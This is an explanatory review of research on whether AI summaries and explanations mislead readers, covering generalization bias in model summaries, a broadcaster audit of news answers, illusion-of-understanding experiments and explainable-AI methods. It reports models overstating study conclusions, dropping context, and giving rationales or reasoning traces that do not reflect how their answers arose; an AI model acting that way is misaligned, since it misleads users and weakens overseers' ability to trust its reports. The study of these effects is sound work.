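People can overestimate how much they learned from a clear text, even when it is accurate and complete. An AI summary may also leave out something they need to know. Readers who know the subject can catch some factual errors, but omissions are harder to catch because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

### A true summary that misleads

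Suppose researchers publish this abstract, which is invented:

> We randomly assigned 60 nurses under 35 at one hospital to take a 20-minute nap halfway through each night shift or to work without one. Over four weeks, the nurses who napped made 25 per cent fewer mistakes on a reaction test at the end of the shift, but just as many errors in giving patients their medicines. We kept naps to 20 minutes because deep sleep usually begins later, and people who wake from it feel groggy. Short naps may help nurses stay alert, but larger trials should confirm this.

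A chatbot might summarise it like this:

Short naps help nurses stay alert on night shifts. In a randomised trial, nurses who napped made 25 per cent fewer mistakes on a reaction test than those who worked straight through.

The second sentence is accurate, and the first is a fair if rather broad version of the main result. But a hospital manager who reads only the summary can't tell whether naps would help a 55-year-old nurse, because it omits the limits of the sample. They also can't tell whether naps make patients safer, because it omits the disappointing result about medicines. Without the causal step about deep sleep, they may well assume that an hour's nap would work better than a 20-minute one. The summary also drops the "may", so they don't know how sure the researchers are.

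The manager has still learned something true. They have an illusion of understanding only if they think they could answer those questions, and the summary makes that easy to believe. Readers of the abstract can tell from the hedge and the result about medicines that the matter is unsettled. Leaving these out also makes the summary easier to read, and readers tend to mistake ease of reading for learning.

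### Claiming more than the study found

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often AI summaries broaden a study's conclusions. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten large language models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broader if the summary turned a result about the people in a study into a claim about a whole category (as in "parental warmth is protective"), moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. By this standard, the first sentence of the nap summary is too broad. The missing result about medicines would not count, so the study covers only some of what a summary can lose.

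The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, and how many of the newer models' summaries did. The second column gives results for a plain request to summarise, and the third for a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
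| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they have not tested this. The request may also have failed to help because a broad claim such as "short naps help nurses" is not inaccurate in the ordinary sense, so asking for accuracy did not tell the models to keep a study's limits. This would not explain why the results got worse. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the text is, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at zero than at 0.7, but many chatbots do not let users change this setting.

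Some of these changes matter much more than others. DeepSeek's summary of one study changed "was associated" to "is associated", which is unlikely to mislead many people. LLaMA's summary of a diabetes trial is more worrying because it called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option". The researchers had concluded that weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but their conclusion included nothing about safety.

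Scientists make broad claims too. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of those came from medical journals, so the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from general science journals. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified these claims, because they were testing only whether the summaries matched the originals.

They also compared AI summaries of the full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, those odds would mean that about 68 per cent of the AI summaries did, making them a little over twice as likely to have one, not five times. The comparison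 left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts were among the most cautious. The experts were also a more demanding standard than university press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025. Companies have since released much more capable ones, so the percentages are not a good guide to current chatbots. Better models may not solve the problem, though, because the newer models in the study generally broadened conclusions more than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee think this may be because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Claude was a partial exception. None of its three versions differed reliably from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had 40 broad conclusions and the abstracts had 20, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference.

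### What readers lose

*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people understand of a passage when they read a summary instead. In the study, 195 people aged 18 to 22 in the United States read passages from the ACT, a college entrance exam, and answered ten multiple-choice questions after each one without looking back at the text. They read one passage without AI and four with different AI tools, one of which replaced the passage with a GPT-4 summary. Participants scored an average of about 69 per cent after the full passage and 62 per cent after the summary.

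The researchers then divided participants by their score on the passage they had read without AI. The stronger readers' scores fell from 82.5 per cent on that passage to 66.5 per cent after they read a summary, while the weaker readers' scores rose from 44.9 to 55.4 per cent. Etkin and colleagues conclude that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones.

All four AI tools appeared to help the weaker group and harm the stronger one, as regression to the mean would predict. Regression could explain much of this pattern, because the researchers sorted people by a single score that partly reflected luck.

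The researchers also divided participants by their earlier scores on the ACT or the similar SAT, which could not be affected by luck with the experiment's passage. The stronger readers still did worse with the summary, falling from 76.5 to 67.6 per cent. The weaker readers no longer gained anything, and their average fell from 66.2 to 61.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The loss for skilled readers therefore looks real, but there is little reason to believe that weaker readers benefited.

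Shanahan on Literacy's *AI and Reading Comprehension* points out that only a handful of studies have tested whether AI can make texts easier to understand, with mixed results. AI can lower a text's estimated reading level by shortening sentences and replacing difficult words. But shortening a sentence can also remove the "because" that connects a cause to its effect, so the reader has to work out the connection.

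Etkin and colleagues found that people understood less from summaries, but they did not ask participants to predict their scores, so the experiment does not show whether participants noticed. Participants rated how effective the tools seemed, and these ratings did not differ between stronger and weaker readers, even though the summary reduced the stronger readers' understanding more. This hints that they had not noticed, but the evidence is weak because rating a tool is different from predicting a score.

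### Missing context in the news

Journalists have found similar gaps in AI answers about current affairs. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the results of one test in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them.

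| Category | Typical problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | The cited source does not support the claim, or there is no source | 31% |
| Accuracy | Facts are wrong or out of date, or quotations are altered | 20% |
| Context | The answer lacks facts or viewpoints that a non-expert needs | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | An opinion appears as a fact, or under the wrong person's name | 6% |
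| Editorialisation | The answer adds a value judgement that was not in the broadcaster's article | 6% of answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content |

Sourcing was the most common problem, largely because of Gemini, but the context category is closest to the nap example. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, which suggests a proportion of about one in nine. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or about six in seven.

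Other answers left out an opposing view or a step in an explanation. Copilot used an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but gave only one side's argument. It also called the spread of bird flu "worrying" without explaining how people might catch it. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23 per cent of its answers, against about 10 per cent for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. If so, users could avoid some omissions by asking for more detail.

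The headline figure warrants some caution. Broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they compete with AI companies for audiences and want governments to regulate those companies. They also did not rate answers by human journalists for comparison, and some may have been stricter than others. The proportion of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26 to 67 per cent between sets of evaluations. The climate example is still plainly misleading, regardless of who judges it.

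The assistants may be improving. In the BBC's own evaluations, the proportion of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent to 37 per cent in about six months, and problems with context fell from 22 to 13 per cent, though the EBU and BBC warn that their methods changed slightly between rounds. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026. Jordaan (2026) provides evidence more recent than those results in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reporting that chatbots can get the facts right while failing on context and judgement. This suggests the problem persists, but does not show whether it has become rarer.

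### Can readers notice what is missing?

Readers can sometimes tell that a kind of information is missing. A careful reader of the nap summary might notice that it doesn't give the number of nurses or their ages, but couldn't tell from it that the researchers also counted medication errors. Similarly, the figure of 25 out of 219 looks complete. Experts will notice more of these gaps because they know what a study of naps or disasters should report.

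Readers can also ask the chatbot for more. In a survey across 45 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that asking follow-up questions was the most common use of chatbots for news, reported by 42 per cent of users. Even a general question like "did anything fail to improve?" could recover the result about medicines, but the reader would still need to think of asking it and open the study to check the reply.

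People rarely open the sources of AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked on an ordinary search result 8 per cent of the time when an AI summary appeared, and 15 per cent when there was none. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since Google shows them for only some kinds of search.

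Google users clicked on a link inside an AI summary in just 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one, according to Pew's researchers, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. The Decoder's headline wrongly gives this as 1 per cent of users. The share of people who occasionally open a source may be much higher.

In surveys, people report opening sources much more often. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33 per cent of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links. Press Gazette puts the 2026 figure at 42 per cent for people who use chatbots for news, ranging from 26 per cent in Denmark to 56 per cent in South Korea. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

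People probably overstate in these surveys how often they check. If a third of people who saw AI search answers often clicked on the links, more than one summary in a hundred should lead to a click. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good. However, the surveys covered different people and products from Pew's study, and chatbot users may check more than people using a search engine.

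The Reuters Institute also found that people who click through from chatbots are more likely than search or social media users to be verifying the news or finding out about its source. This means that people often check only when they have doubts. According to BBC research cited by the EBU and BBC, just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Those people have little reason to open a source, and a summary that leaves out a study's hedges and disappointing results gives everyone else less reason to open it.

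## Do people who learn from AI think they understand more than they do?

An experiment on whether AI gives people illusions of understanding has to measure both how well people think they understand a topic and how well they actually do. It also has to compare people who used AI with people who learned the same thing another way. Few experiments do all of this. Those that come close have conflicting results, partly because they compare AI with different alternatives and use different questions to measure how well people think they understand.

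### The same text, from a chatbot or on a screen

The most direct test is a small study from the University of Chile, *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025), which adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to a chatbot. The researchers had ChatGPT write detailed answers in advance to four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work, and then gave the questions to 102 university students. One group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group had nothing to read.

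The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how good an explanation they could give, wrote the explanation, and rated what they had written. The chatbot group's ratings fell the most, by 0.54 points more than the readers' and 0.90 points more than those of the group with no material. Meyers found that trying to explain anything tends to lower people's confidence in general, but this should have affected all three groups, so the differences between them are more informative than the size of any one drop.

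Fluency cannot be the whole cause of these differences. The chatbot users and the readers saw the same sentences, so easy prose alone should have misled both groups equally. Something about getting the text from a chatbot seems to have made the students' expectations less realistic. Fisher and colleagues found much the same with search engines, where people who looked up an explanation felt more able than people who were given it. Both results fit the idea that people count a source's knowledge as their own.

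It is less clear which feature of the chatbot mattered. Its users typed a question, got an immediate answer and knew it came from ChatGPT, whereas the readers asked no questions and did not know the source of their text. The chatbot users may have credited themselves with ChatGPT's apparent expertise, or they may have taken the ease of getting an answer as a sign of their own ability, which would be another kind of fluency. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some of the readers that ChatGPT had written their text.

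The figures also imply that the readers' ratings fell by only 0.36 points more than those of students who had read nothing. The standard error of each reported comparison was 0.25, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that AI-written text misleads people who read it without a chatbot.

A large drop between two self-ratings could mean that the first was too high or that the second was too harsh. Some independent evidence suggests that the chatbot users had reason to lower their ratings. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a longer account of the experiment, reports that they wrote less accurate explanations than the readers did, judging by coders' ratings and by measures such as length and similarity of meaning. So the chatbot users apparently learned less from the same text and did not expect to, which is an illusion of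 understanding.

The chatbot users may instead have known as much as the readers but put less effort into writing it down. Someone who has just watched a chatbot explain how a zipper works may not want to explain it again, and a short, lazy answer would get a low second rating whatever its writer knew. A quiz with a prize for correct answers would reduce this problem.

The sample is also small, with roughly 34 students in each group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between chatbot users and readers runs from about 0.05 to 1.03 points, so the true difference could be negligible or a full point on the scale. The gap between chatbot users and students with no material is better supported but less interesting, because those students had not just read an explanation that could inflate their expectations.

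### Learning less and feeling it

A much larger project found that people who used a chatbot felt they had learned less than people who used web search. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of them, participants learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, either from a chatbot or by following ordinary Google links. They could take as long and ask as many questions as they wanted. Then they wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

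*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that the chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic than the web searchers' advice. Readers who didn't know which tool each writer had used found the chatbot users' advice less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to follow it. The chatbot users also felt they had learned less than the web searchers felt they had.

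Felt and actual understanding both seem to have been lower with the chatbot. That is a real drawback, but people who notice that they didn't learn much from a summary can go back and read more. The experiments do not rule out a partial illusion. People's ratings of how much they learned and the quality of their advice are on different scales, so the ratings may have fallen less than the quality did.

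Melumad and Yun tested whether the difference arose because the chatbot gave people fewer facts. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their experiment with 1,979 people. Participants could type only one query, and everyone then received the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as one summary in the style of ChatGPT. The people who received the summary still came away with shallower knowledge. In another experiment, both groups used Google to learn about leading a healthier life, but one group had ordinary results and the other had Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above the links. The AI Overview group also came away with shallower knowledge, so the difference does not depend on missing facts or on what people think of ChatGPT.

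Melumad attributes it to the work that a summary saves. A person who opens four pages about vegetable gardens has to decide which advice matters and what to do when two pages disagree about watering. A chatbot user receives a text in which those decisions have already been made. Even a summary that omitted no facts from the original would have this problem.

Melumad and Yun tested whether links to sources would help, using a version of ChatGPT that supplied live web links with its answers. Roughly 800 people took part, and only about one in four clicked on even one link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. People who used this version still reported shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary search. Melumad thinks that once people had a summary, they had little motivation to dig deeper.

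This result only partly fits Nguyen's account of clarity. Nguyen expects people to stop investigating because a subject feels clear to them. Most people in this experiment did stop, but they also reported having learned relatively little, so they may have thought they knew enough to advise an imaginary friend about a garden, which was their task. Hedrih points out that their pay did not depend on how good the advice was. Someone with more at stake, such as a patient reading about their own operation, might click more often.

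The advice is also a doubtful measure of what people knew, because with so little at stake, someone who had learned a lot about compost might still write only three lines. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* used a clearer measure. In that trial, 120 undergraduates studied a topic with or without ChatGPT, and a surprise test followed 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 68.5 per cent for the other group. Judging by the reported statistics, only about 85 of the 120 took the test, so dropouts may have affected the comparison. The result shows how much students remembered, but not whether they had expected to remember more.

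The results of Melumad and Yun conflict less with those of Aslanov and Felmer than they seem to, partly because the two studies used different comparison groups. Melumad and Yun compared chatbot users with web searchers, who may themselves have been overconfident, since several experiments had already found that searching the web inflates people's opinion of their own understanding. If searchers rate their learning at 6 when it deserves a 5, and chatbot users rate theirs at 5 when it deserves a 4, the chatbot users feel they learned less but are just as overconfident. Aslanov and Felmer compared their chatbot users with people who had only read a text, so searching had not inflated the comparison group's ratings.

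The wording of the questions may also matter. When asked "How much did you learn?", people tend to think back over what they did, and someone who spent three minutes on a summary will probably answer modestly. "How good an explanation could you give?" is about what they can do next, so a person could honestly say they learned little from a chatbot and still expect to explain vegetable gardening rather well.

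### Overrating a score the chatbot helped to earn

News reports often cite a different pair of studies, by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, as proof that AI makes people overconfident. Dolan (2025) describes both in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. In the first, 246 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT open beside them, and had to consult it at least once for each question. On average they thought they had got about 17 right, but they had got about 13. This was still about three more than people had scored on the same questions in the past without AI.

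The second study had 452 participants and included a comparison group that worked without AI. The researchers also offered a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their score, in case people in the first study had not bothered to estimate carefully. The AI users again scored higher than the others and overestimated their scores. Without AI, the weakest performers overrated themselves the most, which is the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern. With AI, strong and weak performers overrated themselves by similar amounts. The Dunning–Kruger effect therefore does not hold for people using ChatGPT, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a release from the Finnish research institute HIIT.

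In the first study, people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that learning how chatbots work is not enough to make people realistic about them.

These participants misjudged a score that they and ChatGPT had earned together, which is different from misjudging their own understanding. Most of them pasted questions into ChatGPT and accepted its answers with little checking, so a participant who guessed 17 out of 20 was largely guessing how good ChatGPT is at law school questions. The same participant may have judged accurately how they would have done alone.

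Conversely, someone who knows that ChatGPT gets about two-thirds of such questions right could predict their joint score perfectly, read 20 clear explanations, and wrongly conclude that they can now solve these problems themselves. To detect that mistake, the researchers would have had to take ChatGPT away, ask people to predict their score on 20 new questions, and then give them the questions. Maier counts people as miscalibrated both when they wrongly credit themselves with a success and when they over- or underestimate their performance.

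One of the study's findings does bear on understanding, which is that participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who understood the logic should have felt less sure when ChatGPT got it wrong. Similarly, in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, free use of ChatGPT made students more confident even though some of its advice was incorrect. But these findings are mainly about whether people trust AI answers too much, which they might do without thinking they understand them.

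### When the supervisor asks why

In interviews, some students describe mistaking a chatbot's explanation for their own understanding, which a joint score for the student and the chatbot cannot capture. For *Cognitive offloading and metacognitive calibration in generative AI-mediated doctoral learning*, Gao and Zhang (2026) interviewed 28 doctoral students from six Chinese universities about how they used AI. One management student had asked a chatbot for a theoretical framework and received a set of variables, the relationships between them, and some hypotheses to test. It seemed complete until her supervisor asked why those variables should be connected, and she couldn't say. A philosophy student thought they had understood a concept because the chatbot's paragraph about it was so fluent, then discovered that they could only repeat its wording.

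The supervisor's question had the same effect as the writing task in the zipper experiments. An education student's account bears more directly on summaries. The student was anxious about the number of papers to read, so had a chatbot summarise them and felt relieved to have covered the field, but later realised that "I only covered AI's version of the field."

These stories illustrate the illusion but don't show how common it is. Gao and Zhang chose some of their later interviewees partly because those students had reported being uncertain about what AI gave them. Other students in the study used AI more cautiously, for example to get an overview of a difficult article before reading it. Interviews also capture only the illusions that people have since recognized, so a student whose supervisor never asked about the variables would have had nothing to report.

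### Newer experiments on both sides

Several studies from 2026 compared people's confidence with their performance, and some suggest an illusion of understanding. In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026), students on an algorithms course tried three kinds of learning support. Generative AI raised their confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did, yet it led to the worst quiz results of the three. The researchers call this combination "alarming". They had suspected that students at this level would pay more attention than beginners do to how well they understood the concepts. However, the students who had tried all three kinds of support tended to prefer the alternative to AI for most aspects of the task, perhaps because they sensed that something was missing.

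*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports an experiment in which 85 people, most of them students, each used one of four versions of a chatbot. They spent six to eight minutes learning about an academic concept, rated their understanding out of 5, and answered a question that a researcher marked out of 3. On average, users of an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 and scored 1.90 on the question. Users of a version that made them explain the answers in their own words gave a slightly lower average rating, 4.32, and had a higher average score, 2.36.

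The ordinary chatbot's users were a little more confident but did worse. However, each group had only about 21 people, and the differences in marks between the four versions were small enough to be due to chance. The differences were clearer on a second task, a logic puzzle, where users of the ordinary chatbot averaged only 1.40 out of 4. The experiment only compared how much different chatbots mislead people. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether chatbots mislead people more than textbooks do.

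Participants' average rating of 4.65 may mean only that the chatbot's explanation made sense to them, which it probably did. Nobody told them that such a rating meant expecting nearly full marks, so the two averages do not show that people felt they understood 93 per cent of the concept when they really understood 63 per cent. The same difficulty affects *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, a small trial in which medical students felt more confident about applying information after using a chatbot but did not score significantly higher. If they had underestimated themselves before, the extra confidence may have been justified.

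Other new experiments are evidence against the illusion. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Only some of the students were allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without help. Those who had not been allowed AI scored 56.3 per cent on average, and those who had scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead.

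Contractor and Reyes asked the students who'd had access to AI how much it had changed their test scores, and the students' estimates came close to the measured effect. The kinds of students who gained the most also thought they had gained the most. Students without AI, however, overestimated how much it would have helped them.

The gain in knowledge was modest, since 6.7 points on a five-question test is about a third of a question. Some students with AI access also broke the rules on the first test, though the researchers think this explains only a small part of their lead. The estimates have a more important limitation as evidence about illusions, because a student can know that AI added seven points to their score and still misjudge the score itself, for example by expecting 90 per cent and getting 63.

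One possible reason these students learned more with AI, when other people have learned less, is how they spent their time. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users finished learning sooner than the web searchers. Contractor and Reyes's students spent about the same total time with or without AI, but those with access to it spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more reading and searching for information. AI may harm learning most when people stop at the first answer, and they have less reason to do that in a supervised session of fixed length.

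*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closest to the ideal measure of an illusion because it compared 704 participants' predicted scores on a six-question final test with their actual scores. On average, people in every group did better than they had predicted. Those who had worked without AI beat their predictions by 0.93 of a question, and those with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The researchers found no reliable difference between the five groups, three of which had used AI with added feedback or rewards.

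That conclusion may be slightly too strong for the two groups that matter most here. The gap between people without AI and people with an ordinary assistant is 0.4 of a question, about twice its standard error, so AI may have raised people's expectations a little relative to their performance. However, a single comparison picked out of several is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it made people's estimates of their performance more accurate, because people without AI underestimated themselves. Both groups were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, to a similar degree, unlike the AI users in Fernandes and colleagues' study.

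*Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of a statistics course, found the reverse of the illusion. Students with unrestricted access to a chatbot tended to underrate themselves, while those without one tended to overrate themselves. The researchers treat this result as exploratory. Students who see a chatbot solve a problem in seconds may feel slow by comparison.

The format of AI material can matter more than the fact that AI wrote it. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), participants read passages about the natural and social sciences, then either reread them, read a study guide written by ChatGPT, or filled in the blanks in a ChatGPT guide. The guides did not improve test scores overall, but the people who filled in blanks were less overconfident than both other groups, presumably because being unable to fill in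 a blank showed them what they did not know.

### Ratings and predictions give different answers

The experiments differ in many ways, but their disagreement follows a rough pattern. AI users tend to look overconfident when they rate their own understanding or ability, and more realistic when they give an estimate that researchers can check directly against test scores.

| Study | AI users compared with | Measure of confidence | Were AI users more overconfident? |
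|---|---|---|---|
| Aslanov and Felmer | Readers of the same text | Rating of how well they could explain | Yes |
| *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* | Users of other learning support | Rating of confidence in their learning | Probably |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | Users of chatbots that demand more effort | Rating of understanding | Probably |
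| Contractor and Reyes | Students without AI | Estimate of AI's effect on their score | No |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | People without AI | Predicted score | No reliable difference |

One explanation is that a clear answer from a chatbot might move someone's rating from "I understand this fairly well" to "I understand this very well" without changing how many questions they expect to get right. If so, some of the illusions in the upper rows of the table are changes in how people use the rating scale. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the students who watched the smooth lecturer in Carpenter's study predicted how much they would remember and still overestimated it.

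Asking people to predict a test score may also weaken the illusion the prediction is meant to measure. To guess their score, people have to imagine the test, and some will then realise they couldn't answer much of it. Johnson and colleagues found a similar effect when people merely reflected on whether they could explain a device. Outside the laboratory, people rarely predict a score after reading a chatbot's answer. They just feel they have understood it and carry on, so the ratings may be closer to what happens in ordinary life.

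The pattern could also be a coincidence. The studies that found overconfidence compared AI with other ways of presenting or studying material, while the two that found none compared it with having no AI. Two of the studies that found overconfidence were also small. Nobody has yet asked the same AI users for both a rating and a prediction and then tested them without help, which would show whether the difference is real.

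There is no good evidence so far that people who learn from AI are generally more overconfident than people who learn in other ways. The experiments support the narrower claim that a chatbot can lead people to overrate how well they could explain something, even when its text is no clearer than what other people read. People can also learn less from AI than from doing the work themselves, but in the largest set of experiments they noticed that they had learned less.

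The evidence is thin largely because researchers have rarely compared what learners understand with what they think they understand. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* (Yi, Chen and Wang, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of how language learners monitor and manage their own learning when they use AI. Only one measured how accurately learners judged their own performance. Of the 56 studies published since ChatGPT appeared, 98 per cent collected learners' own reports of how they plan, check and adjust their work, and 66 per cent used only self-reports. Self-reports alone would not reveal an illusion of understanding, because learners who have one are unaware of it.

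## Do AI systems' explanations of their own answers mislead the people who read them?

Someone who learns about zippers from a chatbot, as Aslanov and Felmer's students did, may overestimate how much they know about them. A chatbot's explanation can also make people wrongly think they know how the AI system works, or that they can tell whether its answer is right. A person can make any one of these mistakes without the others.

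An AI system can give a wrong explanation for a right answer, as a physics question in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) shows. The question was what two carts have in common immediately after a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "velocity", but one of its explanations was that velocity is conserved in collisions. In fact, momentum is conserved, so the joined carts move at three-quarters of the first cart's original speed. Someone who believed GPT-3.5's explanation would have the right answer but misunderstand the physics. They would also know very little about how GPT-3.5 had arrived at "velocity", because the researchers had it choose an answer first and only then asked it for a short explanation that sounded sure.

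### Why an explanation may not show how the answer arose

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing people why an AI system gave a particular output. Many of these methods were designed for systems that do one job, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. A feature-importance explanation lists the facts the system used and how far each one moved the prediction up or down. SHAP, a popular method for calculating these effects, uses a formula from game theory.

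Suppose a lender's system predicts a 60 per cent risk of default for applicants who have both a bad credit record and no guarantor, and a 20 per cent risk for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a bad record, half have no guarantor, and the two are unrelated, so the average risk is 30 per cent. An applicant with both problems is 30 points above the average, and SHAP divides those points between the two problems. Learning about the bad record first would raise the estimated risk from 30 to 40 per cent, while learning about it after the missing guarantor would raise it from 40 to 60. SHAP averages these increases of 10 and 20 points, so it attributes 15 points to the bad record and the other 15 to the missing guarantor.

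The arithmetic is correct, but an applicant could easily misread it and think that clearing their credit record would cut their risk by 15 points, to 45 per cent, when it would fall to 20 per cent. The two numbers don't show that the problems matter only in combination.

An after-the-fact rationale, such as GPT-3.5's sentence about the carts, justifies an existing answer. It may have nothing to do with what produced the answer, and a different model may even have written it. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. The steps can influence the answer, but the model may also rely on something it never writes down, or give an answer that does not follow from the steps. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite earlier findings that models do not always follow their own traces, and that correct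 traces and correct answers are only loosely related. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead of the traces.

An explanation that misrepresents how an AI system reached its answer can still help people judge whether that answer is right. If a chatbot guesses the solution to a maths problem and then writes a valid proof, a reader who follows the proof knows the solution is right, but not how the chatbot found it.

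### Sixteen loan requests

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) appears to be the first systematic test of whether explainable AI gives people an illusion of explanatory depth. Forty people supervised over video and 107 others working alone online imagined that they were lending money through a website. A system made of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts about them. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which each fact was shaded red if it had raised the predicted risk and blue if it had lowered it. For one borrower, for example, having three or more dependants had taken seven percentage points off the average risk of 32 per cent. Participants could also load more requests or make one up to see what the system would predict.

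They rated their understanding on a version of Rozenblit and Keil's seven-point scale. A 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how the facts interacted. They then wrote an explanation of how the system worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict in new cases, and saw how many they had got right, rating their understanding again after each step.

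| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average, and the online participants 2.66. Guessing would have produced 1.86, so they had learned something about the system, but not much.

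The supervised group rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation, as people do after trying to explain how a zipper works. The online group's ratings barely changed until they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues count this later drop as part of the illusion, but it is a different kind of evidence, because learning that you got only three of eight questions right is a new reason to lower your rating. The online participants may have missed the gaps in their understanding while writing because they put less effort into the explanation. They spent about seven minutes on it, compared with eleven for the supervised group.

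The experiment shows that people overrated their understanding of the system, but not that the explanations caused them to. Everyone saw the shaded table before the test, so there was no comparison group without explanations. The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after looking at the predictions alone for a few minutes, and the shading added only 0.42, so most of the overconfidence may have been present before they saw any explanations.

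### Explaining how ChatGPT works

Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, applied the same idea to ChatGPT, which many students use without seeing any account of how it works. In spring 2023, they asked 170 high school and university students how well they understood ChatGPT, how likely they were to submit its ready-made text in an assignment, and whether they thought this was morally acceptable. Eighty of the students then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how ChatGPT produces its responses. The other 90 read a message, based on a real one from a university, warning them against using its text.

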